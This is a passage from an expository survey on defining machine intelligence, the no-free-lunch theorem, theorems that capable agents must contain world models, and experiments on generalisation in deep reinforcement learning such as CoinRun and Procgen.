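Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a stated scope of tasks. An agent is more intelligent the greater the generalisation difficulty of the tasks it masters, meaning how far they go beyond what it already knew or had practised, and the less prior knowledge and experience it needed to master them. Suppose two agents both reach the goal in 90% of new grid layouts, one after training on 200 layouts and the other after 20,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this definition. If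 the first agent's programmers had given it a route-finding procedure, the comparison would have to allow for that.

Υ also gives fast learners higher scores, because a slow learner loses reward while it learns. It does not lower an agent's score for prior knowledge. Legg and Hutter accept that even a lookup table as vast as Block's would therefore count as intelligent if it performed well in enough environments. Chollet would instead credit the programmers, because a program's skill may reflect only their intelligence. He argues that a person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn it, since nobody is born knowing the game.

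Chollet thinks that a definition of intelligence has to include the scope of tasks. He compares intelligence with physical fitness: a fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but nobody can survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. They can fit flat shapes together well, solid shapes less well, and four-dimensional shapes hardly at all. Since people are the example of broad intelligence that researchers want to match, Chollet proposes measuring machines on tasks within the human range. His set of puzzles, ARC, relies on knowledge close to what people have from birth.

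This standard is stricter than the usual tests of generalisation in reinforcement learning. Chollet regards new levels of CoinRun, a forerunner of Procgen, as a test of local generalisation only, because they come from a known distribution. Developers who have the level generator can also raise an agent's score by producing as many training levels as they like.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, treats efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence is only that. An elderly mathematician may learn new skills slowly and still solve problems that quicker learners can't. Chollet could answer that this skill is the product of earlier intelligence, but most people would call the mathematician intelligent now. Chollet's formal definition also depends on the choice of programming language, because it measures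 difficulty, knowledge and experience by the length of programs.

### Whether limited resources belong in the definition

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". On this view, an intelligent system never knows everything relevant to its task and never has the time or memory to consider everything it does know. Wang had proposed a version of this definition in the 1990s, and Legg and Hutter argued against it.

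They thought that mentioning limited resources in a definition of intelligence was either superfluous or wrong. If every possible agent has limited resources, the condition excludes nothing. If a future kind of computer escaped those limits, it would be odd to deny that its extremely capable programs were intelligent. They added that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They considered efficiency an important aim for engineers, but not part of intelligence itself.

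Wang claims in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that systems with limited resources have fundamentally different properties from systems with unlimited resources, and that a limited system need not become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. In chess, unlimited memory would allow a lookup table for the whole game, but a player who judges positions by their shared features is using a different method, not a small piece of that table. The rat is a good objection to defining intelligence as ability per gram of brain, but Wang doesn't define it that way.

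Wang's definition assumes both insufficient knowledge and limited resources, and Legg and Hutter reject only the second assumption. AIXI has unlimited computing power, but it doesn't know which environment it is in, so it still has to generalise from what it has observed. Insufficient knowledge is therefore enough to make generalisation necessary. Limited resources also make it necessary, and they are what rules out Block's machine in practice.

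*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in his definition of intelligence. That would bring the definition closer to how people speak of intelligent animals and human experts, and would help exclude systems that always adapt under tight limits but never achieve anything.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A result from the 1990s appears to undermine every attempt to rank learners over a very wide range of environments. Suppose an agent has tried all but three of the doors in a building, and all of them opened. Each remaining door may be unlocked or locked, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible arrangements, all consistent with what the agent has seen.

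If the agent predicts that all three doors are open, it is right about three doors in one of the eight arrangements, two doors in three arrangements, one door in another three, and none in the last. That makes 12 correct predictions, an average of 1.5 per arrangement. Every other prediction gives the same average, because each door is open in four arrangements and locked in the other four.

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on cases outside their training data if every possible problem counts equally. An algorithm built on the assumption that the future will resemble the past does no better, on average, than one built on the opposite assumption.

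David Wolpert, who proved the first of the No Free Lunch theorems, illustrates it in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) with two scientists choosing between the same learning methods. Both test each method on data held back from its training, but one adopts the method that does best and the other adopts the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well.

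If all logically possible problems count equally, no learner is more intelligent than any other. A definition that demands success over a wide range of environments must therefore give some more weight than others. Legg and Hutter correctly point out that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it weights environments unequally. But how agents rank then depends on the weights, which depend on the language used to describe the environments.

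Wolpert weights all problems equally as a tool for studying other cases, not because he recommends treating them as equally likely. He concludes that an algorithm's success depends on how well it matches the actual distribution of problems. He adds that we can't choose an algorithm just by knowing that the distribution isn't uniform. A world could be highly regular in a way that favours the second scientist.

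### Hume's problem and the uniform draw

The theorem resembles a puzzle raised in the eighteenth century by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who asked what justifies induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Logic alone cannot justify it, since it is logically possible that every door tried so far was open and the next is locked. Experience doesn't seem able to justify it either, because arguing that induction will work because it has worked before already relies on induction. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) compares the theorem to the first half of Hume's argument, because it shows that mathematics alone cannot establish that a given learner will succeed.

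A common reply to the claim that all algorithms are equal is that the world is not a uniform draw from all possibilities. Chollet, for example, says that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that critics who stop there accept too much of the burden of proof, because they then have to show what the true distribution is. They think that whoever claims all algorithms are equal should have to justify the assumption behind that claim.

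A uniform draw over environments is a strong assumption, because it implies that nobody can learn anything from experience. Suppose an agent has tried 99 doors out of 100 and found every one open. If all arrangements of open and locked doors are equally probable, the last door is still as likely to be locked as open, and this would be true even after a million open doors. Experience doesn't help any learner predict the next door, so all learners do equally well.

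Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that learners rely on local assumptions rather than a general assumption that the world is suited to learning, which would raise Hume's question again. Many standard algorithms require both data and a model, which is the set of hypotheses the user is prepared to consider. Mathematicians can then prove that the algorithm does well relative to that model. For the doors, the model might assume that one caretaker locks or unlocks the whole corridor. Someone can investigate whether that is true of this building without settling whether nature as a whole is uniform.

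A local assumption also needs support, and that support will usually rest on further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this could lead to an endless regress. Their position is still closer to how people justify predictions, and it fits Kirk and colleagues' view that guarantees about unseen environments need assumptions about the family those environments belong to.

A weaker version of the no-free-lunch theorem holds even without the assumption that environments are drawn uniformly at random. For every algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it fails and some other algorithm succeeds. One such algorithm may still be much better than another in the environments that matter to its users.

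### The dispute over whether people are general

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that people are under an illusion when they think of themselves as general. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

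Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. He argued that a general system could still, in principle, learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models come close to this. He also found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and built airliners.

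LeCun and three colleagues developed his side the following February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They propose replacing artificial general intelligence as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has this if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They consider this closest to Chollet's definition, but they object to his use of the word "general" and of human performance as the benchmark.

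Neither side believes that a finite system can be best at everything. Both admire the human ability to adapt and judge a system largely by what it can learn. Part of their remaining disagreement is about what "general" means. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions of intelligence, including reward, adaptation and efficient learning, and finds that none has won wide agreement. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Chen treats such definitions as more or less satisfactory for a purpose rather than true or false.

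A more substantial difference concerns resources. Hassabis considers what a brain could learn given enough time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues limit it to the time and memory it has, and conclude that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their emphasis on real limits seems right for judging actual systems. With a suitable program and unlimited memory, almost any programmable computer could also, in principle, learn anything computable, so this capacity is a poor measure of how intelligent a system is.

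Hassabis's point about chess and airliners is harder to answer, because it concerns real people with ordinary memories. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but people design aircraft even though they didn't evolve to do so. If that range is wide enough to include aircraft design, the human ability Goldfeder and colleagues describe is already close to what Hassabis calls general.

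Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that universal generality is infeasible, but the theorem is too weak to support that conclusion. Specialists do no better than generalists under the uniform average that the theorem assumes. Under any other distribution, the result depends on how often each task occurs and how much the tasks have in common. Their separate argument from finite resources is more persuasive, because an agent that divides a fixed amount of energy among more unrelated tasks has less for each.

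Their own definition counts only tasks with utility, but they leave it to others to say what utility is, whereas Legg and Hutter specified a weighting. Two people who value different tasks could therefore rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders, as happened with two description languages. Measuring intelligence by learning speed is also open to Chollet's objection that developers can raise the score by supplying prior knowledge, since a system that already knows most of a task will learn the rest quickly.

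The most practical disagreement is over whether to build general or specialised systems. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicted protein structures very accurately by concentrating on that one problem. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share some structure, but it can also do harm when the tasks compete for the same parameters. They expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse than a specialist at each task, unless it contains specialised parts. This exception makes the prediction hard to test, because a single system that sends each task to the right internal specialist would look general to its users. A fair comparison would at least have to give the single system the same total data and computing power as the separate specialists combined.

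## What an agent must know in order to adapt

An agent, whether a specialist or a generalist, may cope with unfamiliar conditions because it has a world model, meaning information from which someone could predict how actions affect the environment. Alternatively, well-chosen habits may be enough. Q-learning and policy-gradient methods seem to support the case for habits, because neither trains the network to predict the next state, which is why researchers call them model-free.

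In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that the proof shows only that some best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state could qualify. Two recent theorems from Google DeepMind connect an agent's success more strongly to what it must have learned. The 2024 theorem covers agents that cope with changes to their environment, and the 2025 theorem covers agents that can reach many goals in one environment.

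### Causes and interventions

Suppose a self-driving van must choose its speed for a road it can't yet see. It rains on 20% of days. The road is wet on 80% of rainy days and on 10% of days without rain.

A causal model of this situation has two parts. The first is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, here from rain to wetness. The arrows may not form a loop. The second is a set of probabilities that describe how each variable depends on its direct causes, here the three percentages.

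An intervention changes a variable from outside. If a street-cleaning lorry soaks the road, the road is wet whatever the weather, and the probability of rain is still 20%. But observing a wet road raises the probability of rain to two-thirds, because the road is wet on 24 days out of 100 and it rains on 16 of those.

Records of rain and wet roads aren't enough to determine which causes the other. A causal model with an arrow from wetness to rain can reproduce the same frequencies, but it wrongly implies that soaking the road makes rain more likely. The mistake does no harm until something interferes with the usual course of events, as many distribution shifts do. New drains, for instance, change how often rain leaves the road wet but don't affect the weather. Richens and Everitt treat shifts as interventions, though they note that some shifts, such as a change in which variables exist, don't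 fit naturally.

### Finding the model in the agent's choices

Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that adapts well enough to a large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The agent receives a description of each shift and responds with a policy. Its regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy in the same environment, must be at most δ under every shift in the set. The set contains all local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as fixing its value or adding a constant. It also contains all mixtures of these, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another happens otherwise.

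The proof shows how to extract the model. An analyst who knows the variables and the rewards, but none of the probabilities, looks for the mixtures at which the agent's best action changes. Suppose driving fast earns the van a reward of 1 on a dry road and 0 on a wet one, while driving slowly earns 0.6 on either. If it is certain to rain, the van drives slowly, because driving fast would earn only 0.2 on average. If a cover keeps the road dry, the van drives fast.

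The analyst now mixes these interventions, so that it rains with probability q and the cover is in place otherwise. Let p be the unknown probability that rain leaves the road wet. Driving fast earns 1 − pq on average, which is better than the 0.6 from driving slowly only while pq is less than 0.4. The van switches to driving slowly at q = 0.5, so the analyst can infer from its choice of speed alone that p = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

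The analyst next mixes a day without rain with a soaked road. Driving fast now earns q times the probability that the road is dry when it doesn't rain. The van changes its choice at q = 2/3, so that probability is 0.9. The road is therefore wet on 10% of days without rain, compared with 80% of rainy days, so rain affects wetness. Because the graph has no loops, wetness doesn't affect rain. The analyst then mixes ordinary weather with a soaked road and finds that the van changes its choice at about q = 0.79. The road is therefore dry on 76% of ordinary days, so it must rain on 20% of them.

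In larger problems the analyst starts with the variables that affect the reward directly, then moves to their causes, and so on, solving for one unknown probability at a time. The agent may never have observed some of these variables. The method fails only in environments with exact coincidences, for example where a variable changes the spread of the rewards but never their average, and so doesn't affect the best decision.

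An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate of p. If the van's regret can be as high as 0.02, the van may choose either speed when their expected rewards differ by at most 0.02, which happens for q between 0.475 and 0.525. The analyst's estimate of p then falls between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that the possible error in such estimates grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. Weak causal links may also be missing from the recovered graph.

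They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy under any of these shifts. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to relearn the job, so making good decisions from the first day requires knowing how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

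The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Records of rain and wet roads don't show which causes the other, so no method that learns only from them can guarantee low regret under all these shifts, however many records it has. Such a guarantee requires further assumptions, or data from days when something interfered.

### Actions with consequences and unannounced shifts

The van's speed doesn't affect the weather or the road, and the 2024 theorem covers only decisions that leave the environment unchanged in this way, such as predictions and classifications. In most reinforcement learning, actions do change the environment. In the three-by-three grid, for example, every move changes the agent's position and so its later options. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a corresponding result for agents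 whose actions change the environment, such as an industrial robot that moves about and transforms products, and shows how to apply it to sequences of decisions under partial observation.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, which explains the paper for other researchers, calls this unnatural because real agents have to detect changes with their senses. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting to an unknown shift is harder than adapting to a known one, so it requires all the knowledge that adapting to a known one does. This is correct, but it applies only to agents that succeed at the harder task. An agent whose observations don't reveal the shift, like the grid agent that sees only its own square, may be unable to adapt, and then the theorem doesn't apply to it.

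*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must work out the shift from experience. If two buildings have identical lobbies, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must usually reach the lobby with different memory contents, because otherwise it would turn the same way each time. Yamin and colleagues prove a general version of this. But a single remembered fact, such as the colour of the front door, could be enough to tell the buildings apart. To recover the dynamics from the memory, they also require it to contain enough information to estimate how well each action would serve a range of additional test goals.

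The size of the set of shifts is probably the least realistic assumption, since few agents, if any, could cope with every possible intervention on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to need only part of the causal model, but their theorem doesn't specify which part.

### Reaching many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs in order or find an engineer and report the fault.

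The agent's failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent could achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time, and similarly for every other goal with up to n sub-goals. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

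As in the 2024 proof, the analyst looks for the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a move up from a slippery square works 30% of the time. The agent must try this move ten times, returning to the square after each attempt. It can aim for more than r successes or for at most r, and its first action shows which it has chosen. The probability of more than two successes is 62%, so with r = 2 the best agent aims for more than two. The probability of more than three is 35%, so with r = 3 it aims for three or fewer. From this change the analyst can infer that the move works between 25.9% and 35.5% of the time. More attempts would narrow the range, and an imperfect agent would widen it.

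For a transition with P = 0.5, an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.1 has an error of at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. The estimate of the probability derived from its policy therefore lies between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. Agents that usually fail must also know a good deal if their goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, the error bound is the same at n = 451.

In practice, an agent may do well on most goals but fail completely on a few, which makes its worst-case δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. Richens and colleagues trained such agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

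### Rare transitions

The bound is much less informative about rare events. For P = 0.001, the same agent, with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, has an error of at most about 0.007, which is nearly seven times P. The agent's policy could therefore be consistent with the event never happening, or with it happening more than seven times as often as it really does. The bound falls to the size of P only when n reaches about 2,200 sub-goals, and to a tenth of P only at about 222,000. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited horizon or an imperfect success rate need not have learned every improbable transition.

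Many accidents begin with an unlikely transition, such as a brake failing or a child running into the road. Suppose a robot can take a short route with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision or a detour with none. If the goal is simply to arrive, the short route succeeds 99.9% as often as the detour. A robot that always takes the short route would easily meet a standard that allows a 10% failure rate, even if it has learned nothing about collisions. Over 1,000 trips, it has a 63% chance of at least one collision. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows about the dangers around it.

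A designer can make such knowledge matter by attaching a large penalty to collisions, as with the lava in the grid. If a collision lost the agent 1,000 points and arriving earned it 1, ignoring the risk would lose it about one point per trip on average, so an agent with low regret could not ignore it. However, the 2025 theorem counts all failures equally. It also assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state, which rules out fatal accidents and the lava square that ends an episode.

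In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single failure rate can describe a real agent. They prove that if an imperfect agent considers only the present state and its goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it will fail more often than that on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at transitions that had passed the test, but it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper lay at transitions that had failed.

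For transitions that pass, Lu and colleagues prove a different bound:

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.043 for P = 0.5, a clear improvement on 0.105. For P = 0.001 it is about 0.012, or twelve times P, which is worse than the earlier bound. Their main accuracy measurements also left out transitions with probabilities below 0.05 or above 0.95. The test requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference. Simulators and records can supply one for common events, but good estimates are hardest to get for rare events.

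### Immediate goals, random choices and hidden states

An agent that cares only about the result of its next action needs no world model in this sense. Suppose it wants to reach a certain square on its next move, and "up" is more likely than "right" to take it there. It goes up whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49. An observer can tell from this choice which probability is larger, but can't put a limit on either one alone. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing more can be learned about any transition probability, even from a perfect agent of this type. Longer goals are different because they force the agent to compare its chances of success on different paths.

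The van also makes only one decision, but under the 2024 theorem it must know the probabilities. This is because it has to do well in many versions of its environment, including mixtures in which a small error in a probability changes the best speed. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent that can predict the next combination of rain and wetness can plan for any goal without knowing whether the rain causes the wetness or the reverse, but it needs to know this once somebody interferes with one of them.

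The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes both assumptions. The new proof requires an agent that chooses at random to have a failure rate δ below 0.5, because an agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin over every pair of options and reveal nothing. The bound is also looser. For goals with 51 sub-goals and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 when P = 0.5 and about 0.07, or 70 times P, when P = 0.001. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, are enough to recover the probabilities from an agent that doesn't randomise.

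Cifuentes's result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and there is no penalty for taking a long time. After its first action, the agent can move at random and still succeed as often as any other agent, so it only has to judge in advance which outcome is more likely. It may reach its goal without knowing it. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent to which all states looked the same could act perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open how much a good agent must know when goals refer to observations, which is closer to the position of a robot with a camera.

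### Whether the agent uses the model

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) argued that intelligent systems don't need a central model of the world. He built mobile robots from separate activities that ran in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and action. The robots operated in ordinary offices without supervision. As Richens and colleagues summarise his position, the world is its own best model, so a robot can look at its surroundings instead of storing a description of them.

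The theorems count against one part of this view. If an agent can reach a wide range of distant goals, its policy contains the information needed to simulate its environment, so its designer hasn't avoided the difficulty of learning a model by not building one. The theorems are still consistent with what Brooks said about his robots, because a robot that only has to avoid desks is close to the agent with immediate goals. The either-or goals in the 2025 proof also make the agent commit itself with its first action, before it has seen any results. In many real tasks, an agent can observe first and decide later, so it may need to know much less. But if it must act before a danger is visible, as when a car approaches a blind bend, it still has to predict the danger.

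*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* raises a different objection, that the theorems describe an agent's behaviour and not its internal workings. It compares them with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in economics, which shows that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising a numerical utility, but not that they calculate utilities. The recovered causal model also depends on which variables the analyst asks about. The same agent could yield one model in terms of salt intake and blood pressure and another in terms of diet and life expectancy, and it would be odd to call both the agent's own model.

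If a lookup table like Block's listed the best action for every goal and history, an analyst could extract accurate transition probabilities from it, even though the table only matches entries. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, likewise notes that the causal theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally.

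The objection doesn't make the theorems trivial. One can attribute beliefs and desires to an agent that acts at random, but those beliefs needn't match the world. The procedures described here, however, recover the true probabilities within a stated error, so the table must contain that information, and whoever compiled it must have obtained it somehow. The objection does rule out treating the recovered model as an explanation of the agent's behaviour, or assuming that the agent will follow the model in situations where nobody has shown the agent to be competent.

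Evidence that a network uses a model has to come from inside the network. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered it, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even when the new position lay outside the training distribution. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation, although the representation covers only the current state of the board, not the effects of actions.

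Richens and colleagues hope that an auditor could extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. But the known procedure, at least for the causal theorem, requires unlimited exact queries to the agent's policy. With a real agent that sometimes chooses at random, each query would return only a single action. *Math for AI safety* lists as an open problem how many such queries an auditor would need to get a reliable answer.

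## How well deep reinforcement learning agents do in new environments

The theorems describe what an agent must have learned if it copes well with many changes or many goals. Only experiments can show whether ordinary training produces such agents, and few researchers ran suitable experiments before about 2018.

### Testing agents where they trained

Deep reinforcement learning first became famous for playing Atari video games. Researchers trained an agent on a game and reported its score on the same game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the most common benchmarks still encouraged this. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, researchers routinely hold some examples back for testing. Reinforcement learning researchers had no such habit, partly because the field's standard model describes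 an agent that keeps learning in one environment and tries to collect as much reward there as it can. Under that model, a high training score counts as success.

Researchers knew that an agent could get a high score by memorising a game that always runs the same way. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) describes Brute, a program that ignored the screen and searched for good fixed sequences of button presses. It beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 Atari games. To catch such programs, researchers added randomness when they evaluated agents, for example by starting the agent from a random position or by using "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose. One unexpected repeat means the rest of a fixed sequence no longer matches what is happening in the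 game, so a network that still scored well seemed to have learned the game.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that a small change to a game can sharply reduce a trained agent's reward. They built an editable copy of Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns reward for travelling along each line of a grid for the first time. In one test, they filled in a single line segment before play began. This put the player slightly closer to finishing the level, but a trained agent earned only about a tenth of its usual reward. Witty and colleagues called good performance in the training environment the weakest form of generalisation, and noted that much earlier work had used it to judge success.

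### Memorised mazes

Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 small grid mazes and tested them on mazes they had never seen. The mazes contained objects with positive or negative rewards, and the highest possible score in each was 2.1. In the simplest type of maze, the best agents scored 2.1 in training however many mazes they trained on. Their average score on new mazes, however, rose with the number of training mazes, from −0.1 with 10 to 1.2 with 100, 2.0 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 10,000.

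Researchers call this overfitting, which means learning details of the training environments that don't carry over to others. Zhang and colleagues then tested how much a network could memorise. They reversed the reward of each object in the training mazes with a probability of one half, and kept each maze's rewards fixed throughout training. An object's appearance no longer showed whether to collect it, so an agent could do well only by remembering individual mazes. Agents trained on 1,000 of these mazes still averaged 2.0 in training, and those trained on 10,000 averaged 1.2. Both groups scored about −0.1 on new mazes.

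When Zhang and colleagues retested overfitted agents on their training mazes with random starts and sticky actions, the scores stayed high, so the added randomness didn't reveal the overfitting. A repeated action moves the agent only slightly off course, and an agent that has memorised the maze can find its way back. A network that has memorised its environments more flexibly than Brute can therefore pass the check that exposes Brute.

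The network's design also affected how well agents generalised. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors to every part of an image, while a plain network has to learn separately what an object looks like in each position. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, both types scored 2.1 in training, but the convolutional agents scored 2.0 on new mazes and the plain ones 1.6. An object in these mazes is worth the same wherever it stands, and the convolutional design builds in something close to that assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that learning depends on local assumptions of this kind. When the rewards were random, the assumption was false and didn't help.

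### Changed physics

The mazes varied in layout but always followed the same rules. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) varied the dynamics instead. They used six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a one-legged robot called Hopper travel 20 metres. Each task came in three versions. The first kept physical parameters such as mass, friction and motor power at their default values, the second drew them at random from a moderate range around the defaults, and the third from more extreme values on either side of that range.

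Packer and colleagues tested agents on six tasks. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, succeeded in an average of 78% of episodes when trained and tested on the default version of each task, and 71% when trained and tested on a moderate range of values. The average was 48% when the test conditions differed from the training conditions, for example when agents trained on the moderate range were tested on extreme values. Success fell much further on one of the tasks, Hopper, from 86% to 40% and then 10%. Agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic method, averaged 78%, 77% and 64% under the same three conditions.

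The size of these drops depends partly on the ranges, which Packer and colleagues chose by hand so that an agent trained on the defaults would struggle in the moderate version and fail in the extreme one. The more informative result is that varying the physics during training let ordinary algorithms cope fairly well with similar variation afterwards.

Two methods designed to improve generalisation did worse overall. EPOpt trains mainly on the episodes that go worst. Combined with PPO, it raised success under unfamiliar conditions from 48% to 59%, but combined with A2C it usually failed to learn even the default task. RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts for two episodes in the same environment, so it can use the first to learn how the environment behaves. It was hard to train, and succeeded in at most 34% of episodes under unfamiliar conditions. Later work with much larger networks and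 many more environments had more success with the same idea.

### Success against number of training levels

Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun to measure how many environments an agent must train on to do well in new ones. The agent controls a character that starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply. They then tested each agent on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels completed by agents with a simple three-layer network and by agents with a deeper one.

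| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the three-layer agent failed on about one training level in 180 but on one new level in three. As the number of training levels grew, its training score fell and its score on new levels rose, so the three-layer agent with the highest training score did worst on new levels. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap between its two scores below two percentage points. These figures measure only how often the agent reached the coin, and later experiments with CoinRun showed that an agent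 can reach the coin without that being its goal.

Agents needed more training levels to generalise in more complicated games. Agents trained on 1,000 randomly generated mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares solved 92% of those mazes but only 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, they solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried several techniques from supervised learning on agents with 500 training levels, such as covering random rectangles of the image with solid colour. Each technique narrowed the gap somewhat, but making the agent's actions more random helped more. In the maze experiments, agents overfitted despite added randomness, although random starts improved their scores on new mazes a little. The two sets of results are compatible if the amount by which randomness reduces overfitting depends on the game. Neither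 set suggests that randomness can replace testing on new levels.

Procgen extended the method to sixteen games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Larger networks again generalised better.

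They also approximated the way researchers had trained agents on Atari games by having an agent play the levels in a fixed order and return to the first level whenever it failed. In most games the agent became competent on the first several levels, which they called an "illusion of meaningful progress". When they put the levels in a random order, the agent turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

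### Why the best policy in training can be a poor one elsewhere

Overfitting also happens in supervised learning, but Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argued in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that reinforcement learning has an additional difficulty, which they demonstrated with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and names its category. Each time it guesses wrong, it loses a point and has to guess again from the same picture. The episode ends when it guesses correctly.

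The picture contains everything needed to determine the category, so the best possible policy always names the right one at once. An agent can learn to do this for every training picture. But when an agent trained by ordinary deep Q-learning misjudges a new picture, it repeats the same wrong answer at every step, because its policy depends only on the picture, which hasn't changed.

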